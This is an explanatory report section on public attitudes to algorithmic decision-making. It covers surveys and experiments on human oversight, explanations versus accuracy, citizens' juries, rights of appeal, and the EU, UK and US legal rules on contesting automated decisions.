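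People who want to oversee an AI system well can still fail if the task is badly designed. Faas and colleagues held workshops in which experts in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was bad at grading. Checking fewer cases may produce better oversight, though the workshops were too small to measure how many errors each approach caught.

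### Can people tell real review from nominal review?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came closest to testing whether a nominal human role is enough. The average fairness rating was 0.20 points higher when an official occasionally reviewed cases than under full automation, and another 0.36 points higher when an official closely reviewed every case. But even the official with the lesser role analysed some cases and could overrule any of them. A reviewer who approves everything might have scored no better than full automation.

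In a survey of earlier research, Rasel and colleagues discuss a finding that suggests merely having human oversight may not make a decision seem fairer. But the American job seekers seemed to care little whether the human who made the final decision would ever see their application.

The difference may be due to how plainly the description states what the human does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants that officials usually relied on the computer alone. A bank or an employer is more likely to tell applicants that its staff make the final decision, which could mean either close review or a click on "confirm". So people can distinguish real review from nominal review when someone explains the difference, but applicants seldom get that explanation.

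In the Rutgers survey, 76% of Americans said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and the same share said companies should disclose when it makes decisions about customers. People would learn from such a notice that the software exists, but not how often a reviewer examines a case, how long that takes or how many of the software's decisions the reviewer changes. Even a promise that a human checks every case would leave people unsure how long the checks take and how many decisions change, and the experts in the grading workshops could have kept that promise while spending 15 seconds on each answer.

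## How much do explanations and a right of appeal matter?

A refused applicant can seldom find out how carefully staff checked the software's work, but explanations and appeals are safeguards that applicants can use themselves. They can learn from an explanation which facts counted against them, and they can appeal to get the institution to look at the decision again.

Explanations and a right of appeal are both popular in surveys. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked people in the UK what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. Laws and regulations came first, at 72%, but 65% chose procedures for appealing against decisions made by AI, and 61% chose information on how AI systems had made decisions about them. Respondents could choose several answers without giving anything up. People want explanations less when providing them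 makes the system less accurate, especially in medicine. A right of appeal makes people think better of a procedure, but there is less evidence that it makes them accept the decision.

### Is an explanation worth a loss of accuracy?

The same survey asked what should happen when explanation and accuracy conflict. Respondents read that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that their decisions may not always be explainable. Only 8% said accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62% thought a decision should always come with an explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute conclude that the public strongly prefers explanations to accuracy.

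That conclusion is too strong. The 62% seems to include the 37% who said that humans, not computers, should always make these decisions and be able to explain them. If so, only 25% wanted a computer to decide and to explain every decision. The 37% rejected decisions by computer, so their answers don't show how they would choose between an accurate system and an explainable one. Rejecting the computer was the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over, while those aged 18 to 34 most often said that a system should *sometimes* give an explanation even if this reduces accuracy.

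The question also left out how much accuracy people would lose in exchange for an explanation. Someone might accept one extra mistake in 1,000 decisions, but not one in ten.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, examined the conflict between interpretability and accuracy in seven studies with 2,475 people. They first asked about interpretability alone. In one study, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that they could understand the AI's decisions in 20 uses. The median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. The ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one to a human, so people seem to want an explanation even when a human makes the final decision.

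Representative samples in the United States and the UK gave the importance of explanations almost identical average ratings, 3.70 and 3.68. People thought explanations were more important when more was at stake and when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines or jobs. Greater accuracy hardly reduced the ratings, which still averaged at least 3.72 when the AI was right 90% of the time.

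The researchers then had participants trade accuracy against explainability on a slider, which ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in a representative American sample of 1,344. Higher stakes and greater scarcity moved them further towards accuracy, although the same conditions had made them rate explanations as more important. These findings are compatible, because people can want both accuracy and explanations more when a decision matters more, and still give accuracy priority.

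On average, participants in both samples leaned only slightly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference. That is surprising, because an AI that was "not at all accurate" would be useless however good its explanations were. Participants may not have taken the ends of the slider literally, or many may have chosen a point near the middle. Nussberger and colleagues warn that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive. In the larger sample, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny.

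### The verdicts of two citizens' juries

In a citizens' jury, members of the public spend several days hearing experts and debating a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 each. The organisers chose them to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment.

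The jurors chose between three systems in each of four scenarios. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which facts mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
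|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, the jurors put accuracy first by a large margin. For recruitment, most chose the compromise, and even in criminal justice fewer than half wanted the full explanation. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the compromise, while the Manchester jurors divided equally between the three systems.

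The jurors' reasons help explain the pattern. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not what order the balls came up in. Jurors also noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke. In recruitment, they doubted that there was always one best person for a job, and they thought better selection would mainly help the recruitment companies, but feedback could help rejected candidates do better next time.

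Some jurors questioned what "accurate" meant outside medicine. A scan either shows a stroke or it doesn't, but a recruitment model may learn from employers' past choices, including their prejudices. A high accuracy score means less if the model is repeating biased judgements. Jurors thought an explanation would make such bias easier to notice and challenge, though some also expected AI to be less biased than human recruiters or police officers.

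The expert witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the healthcare scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could both speak for the people affected. The witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were professionals who might use the systems. A rejected job applicant might have persuaded more jurors that accuracy also matters to candidates, or that explanations matter to them.

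In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people, who heard no witnesses, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accuracy with full transparency, 85% with partial transparency and 95% with none. Each participant considered only one field: medicine, hiring, credit or criminal justice.

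People again favoured accuracy more in medicine. The odds of preferring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high there as in hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But these differences were much smaller than those between the juries' votes. The field and the other features that the researchers varied together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. Describing a system as wrong 5% of the time instead of right 95% of the time made no clear difference.

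Participants in this experiment imagined running the system, and an applicant refused by it would have different interests. The experiment still suggests that the difference the juries found between medicine and other fields is real, but that the five days of debate, the witnesses or the small number of jurors made it look larger than it is.

### Why the answers seem to conflict

In the UK survey, people were asked about decisions in general, were given no accuracy figures, and could say that humans should decide. Their answers therefore reflected opposition to algorithmic decisions as well as demand for explanations. Nussberger and colleagues did not offer a human decision-maker as an option and asked people to weigh explanations against accuracy. The juries had to choose between whole systems for particular jobs, and they knew roughly how each system compared with a human expert. Somebody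 could consistently want explanations in principle, accept an excellent system for detecting strokes that can't explain its results, and object to a recruitment system that can't explain its decisions.

How much explanations matter depends on the field, partly because accuracy benefits the patient in medicine but mainly the bank in lending. A refused borrower may gain more from learning what to change before applying again. This would also explain why jurors saw explanations as more useful to job applicants than to kidney patients.

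Van der Veer and colleagues point out that relatively simple models, which are easier to explain, can sometimes match the accuracy of complex ones. In those cases, people who rank accuracy first have no reason to give up the explanation.

### What people want to do with an explanation

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five three-hour workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker*, in which 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States discussed AI in stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scoring and law enforcement. The workshops can't show how common an opinion is, but they do show what people hope to get from an explanation.

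Many participants wanted an explanation so they could find mistakes. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Others wanted to know how to improve their credit score or their next job application, and some saw an explanation as a sign of respect. Participants saw less need for an explanation when the facts were obvious, such as when a camera photographs a car going through a red light.

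A group in Germany worried that if all employers used the same AI, it might reject a hundred applications from the same person for the same reason. At present, an applicant whom one employer turns down can try others, which may use different criteria. An explanation would only partly solve this problem, by telling the applicant what the reason was. Without one, the group feared, someone the system had misjudged would have no way out of these repeated rejections.

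An appeal can sometimes replace an explanation. One American doubted they would understand the technical details and was willing to choose the most accurate system without them, as long as they could appeal the result and discuss it with someone. They might still find it hard to win an appeal without knowing what had gone wrong.

More explanation does not guarantee better appeals. In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule were less likely to challenge refusals based on faulty reasoning than people who saw a simple list of data.

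### Testing explanation, oversight and appeal separately

Real procedures often combine several safeguards, which makes it hard to see which one people value. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated them in an experiment with 267 people. Participants read about Kim, who had applied online for a loan and received a refusal a few hours later. The researchers randomly varied four things:

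- whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday;
- whether the bank explained its decision;
- whether a human expert oversaw the process;
- whether Kim could contest the initial decision, contest the decision-maker, or do neither.

The explanation made participants think that the bank had treated Kim more fairly in the information it gave, and the chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. Both effects were substantial. The explanation accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings of the information's fairness that the other factors left unexplained, and the chance to contest accounted for 14% in ratings of the procedure's fairness.

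Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no effect. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, by contrast, close review by an official raised fairness ratings. One possible reason is that their participants never learned the outcome, while Kim's loan had already been refused. People may find a human overseer less reassuring when they know the overseer let a refusal stand.

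Part of the effect of contesting was almost automatic, because one of the seven questions about the procedure was whether the decision could be corrected. The answers to that question changed the most, but participants also felt that Kim had more of a voice. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| What participants rated | Kim can't contest | Kim can contest the initial decision | Kim can contest the decision-maker |
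|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim's influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All of these averages are negative. Participants viewed the process more favorably when Kim could contest the decision, but on average they still thought Kim had little say and little influence. An appeal comes after the bank has decided, and the bank may uphold its decision.

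The participants' comments show that no safeguard satisfied everyone. Of the 133 who read a version without an explanation, 115 asked for detailed reasons. Of the 134 who read one with an explanation, 51 wanted to know more about the process or the software, while 23 warned that more information could make it harder to understand. Across all versions, 75 people asked for more human involvement, and 47 mentioned speed as an advantage of involving fewer people.

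The results also depend on how an institution designs the appeal. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made a decision seem fairer. So an institution can't assume that just any appeal form will make it seem fairer.

### Why people want a human to hear the appeal

People generally prefer that a human, rather than a second algorithm, review an algorithm's decisions. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is partly because people see humans as easier to influence, and not only because they expect humans to be more accurate. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

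Woodruff and colleagues describe a similar wish as *negotiability*, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. Participants thought AI applied rigid rules and missed things that are hard to specify, such as whether an applicant would fit into a team. A borrower might want to tell a loan officer about a new job that starts next month, even though the form has no box for it. The borrower may accept that the software processed every fact correctly and still think it should not make the final decision.

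However, negotiation can make decisions less equal. If a loan officer makes an exception for a borrower who argues well, another borrower with the same finances but less confidence may not get one. Participants in a study by Yurrita and colleagues were also torn between a standard process that treats everyone alike and one that considers personal circumstances. A reviewer can reduce this conflict by considering new facts from every applicant under the same rules, but that takes staff time and loses some of the speed that people like about automated decisions.

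*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses policy submissions on algorithmic decisions and finds that they mostly recommend existing routes for challenging them, such as complaints procedures, ombudsmen and administrative review bodies, along with human review. Few discuss whether these routes are suitable. They were set up to deal with human mistakes and prejudices, and someone who is good at spotting an official's carelessness may not know how to look for a fault in a model.

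### What exactly can a person contest?

According to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne online publication, it is often unclear what people can challenge. They might dispute the data, the result of a process that worked as intended, or the use of an algorithm in the first place. These objections call for different kinds of appeal.

Suppose the loan model from the first section gives an applicant a score of 35%, above the bank's cut-off of 30%, because the file contains somebody else's debt. An explanation and a simple correction procedure are enough here, because the applicant can point to the mistake, the bank can remove the debt, and the model can calculate a new score.

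Now suppose that 100 applicants have accurate files and correctly calculated scores of 35%. The bank refuses them all, although 65 of them would have repaid. The model worked as its designers intended, so these 65 will lose their appeals if the reviewer only checks the data and the arithmetic. An appeal can help them only if the reviewer may consider facts that the model did not use, or may lend to some people above the cut-off.

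A third kind of complaint comes from applicants who object to any use of software. A human can decide such an applicant's case afresh, but the bank will still use the model for everyone else. Only a regulator, a court or the bank itself can decide whether the bank should use the model at all. The 65% of people in the UK who said appeal procedures would make them more comfortable may have had any of these arrangements in mind.

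### Do appeals make the decision acceptable, or only the procedure?

The experiment on Kim's loan is good evidence that people rate a procedure more favourably when it includes a way to contest the outcome. It is weaker evidence about how they view the refusal itself. Participants who rated the procedure as fairer also tended to rate the whole process as fairer, and this link was stronger than the one between how fair they thought the information was and overall fairness. But the link is a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire. Participants also judged somebody else's loan, and the researchers did not ask whether Kim should put up with the result.

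Martin and Waldman tested the question more directly, using vignettes about decisions by companies. Many common measures, including notices and impact statements, did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal process did better, and could make decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate. Decisions with good outcomes already seemed more legitimate, so an appeal probably matters most to people who are refused.

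Someone can think a company was entitled to make a decision and still think the decision was wrong, so legitimacy is not quite the same as acceptance. To measure acceptance, researchers would have to question refused applicants again after they had lost a real appeal. Some might accept the result because a person had listened to them, while others might feel they had been turned down twice.

On present evidence, appeals clearly improve people's opinion of the procedure and may make an unfavourable decision seem more legitimate. They have not been shown to make people content with a refusal.

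### Would people take an algorithm to court?

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested whether people are less likely to challenge a decision when they see no human to blame. Its survey experiment on decisions about jobs and unemployment in the United States found little sign of this. If anything, respondents were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over a problematic decision when an algorithm had made it than when a human had.

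Respondents also judged algorithms more harshly than humans for the same decisions. They thought the algorithms were more prone to error and less transparent, but did not consistently think they were more biased. This fits the demand for explanations and appeals, since an explanation addresses the lack of transparency and an appeal can correct errors. Non-Hispanic white respondents judged the algorithms more harshly than Hispanic and non-white respondents did, although minorities are sometimes more likely to be harmed when the software fails.

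People who say they would sue may not do so, because a real case takes money and time. The number of people who complain or sue is therefore a poor measure of acceptance. A bank that receives few appeals may have satisfied customers, or it may have customers who don't know that it used software to judge them, can't identify a mistake or expect to lose.

Many people also want protection that doesn't depend on individual complaints. In the survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. When asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop it. People over 55 were more likely to choose the regulator than the companies,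 while those under 45 were more likely to choose the companies.

### What the law offers

Existing legal rights meet these demands only in part. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest a fully automated decision with serious effects if the decision was allowed because of a contract or their explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

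The right to an explanation was long in doubt. Van der Veer and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions it in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In 2025, however, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data.

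Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with a system's help. If an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk system, the person affected can ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not provide an appeal. If a loan officer reads a score and then refuses an applicant, the applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation under the AI Act but not necessarily a right to contest the refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR.

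The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions more widely than the EU does, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the United States, lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, went further for important decisions in fields such as jobs, loans and housing. It required a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

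The start dates for the newest rights have been uncertain. Colorado's legislators voted in 2025 to delay their law from February to June 2026. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
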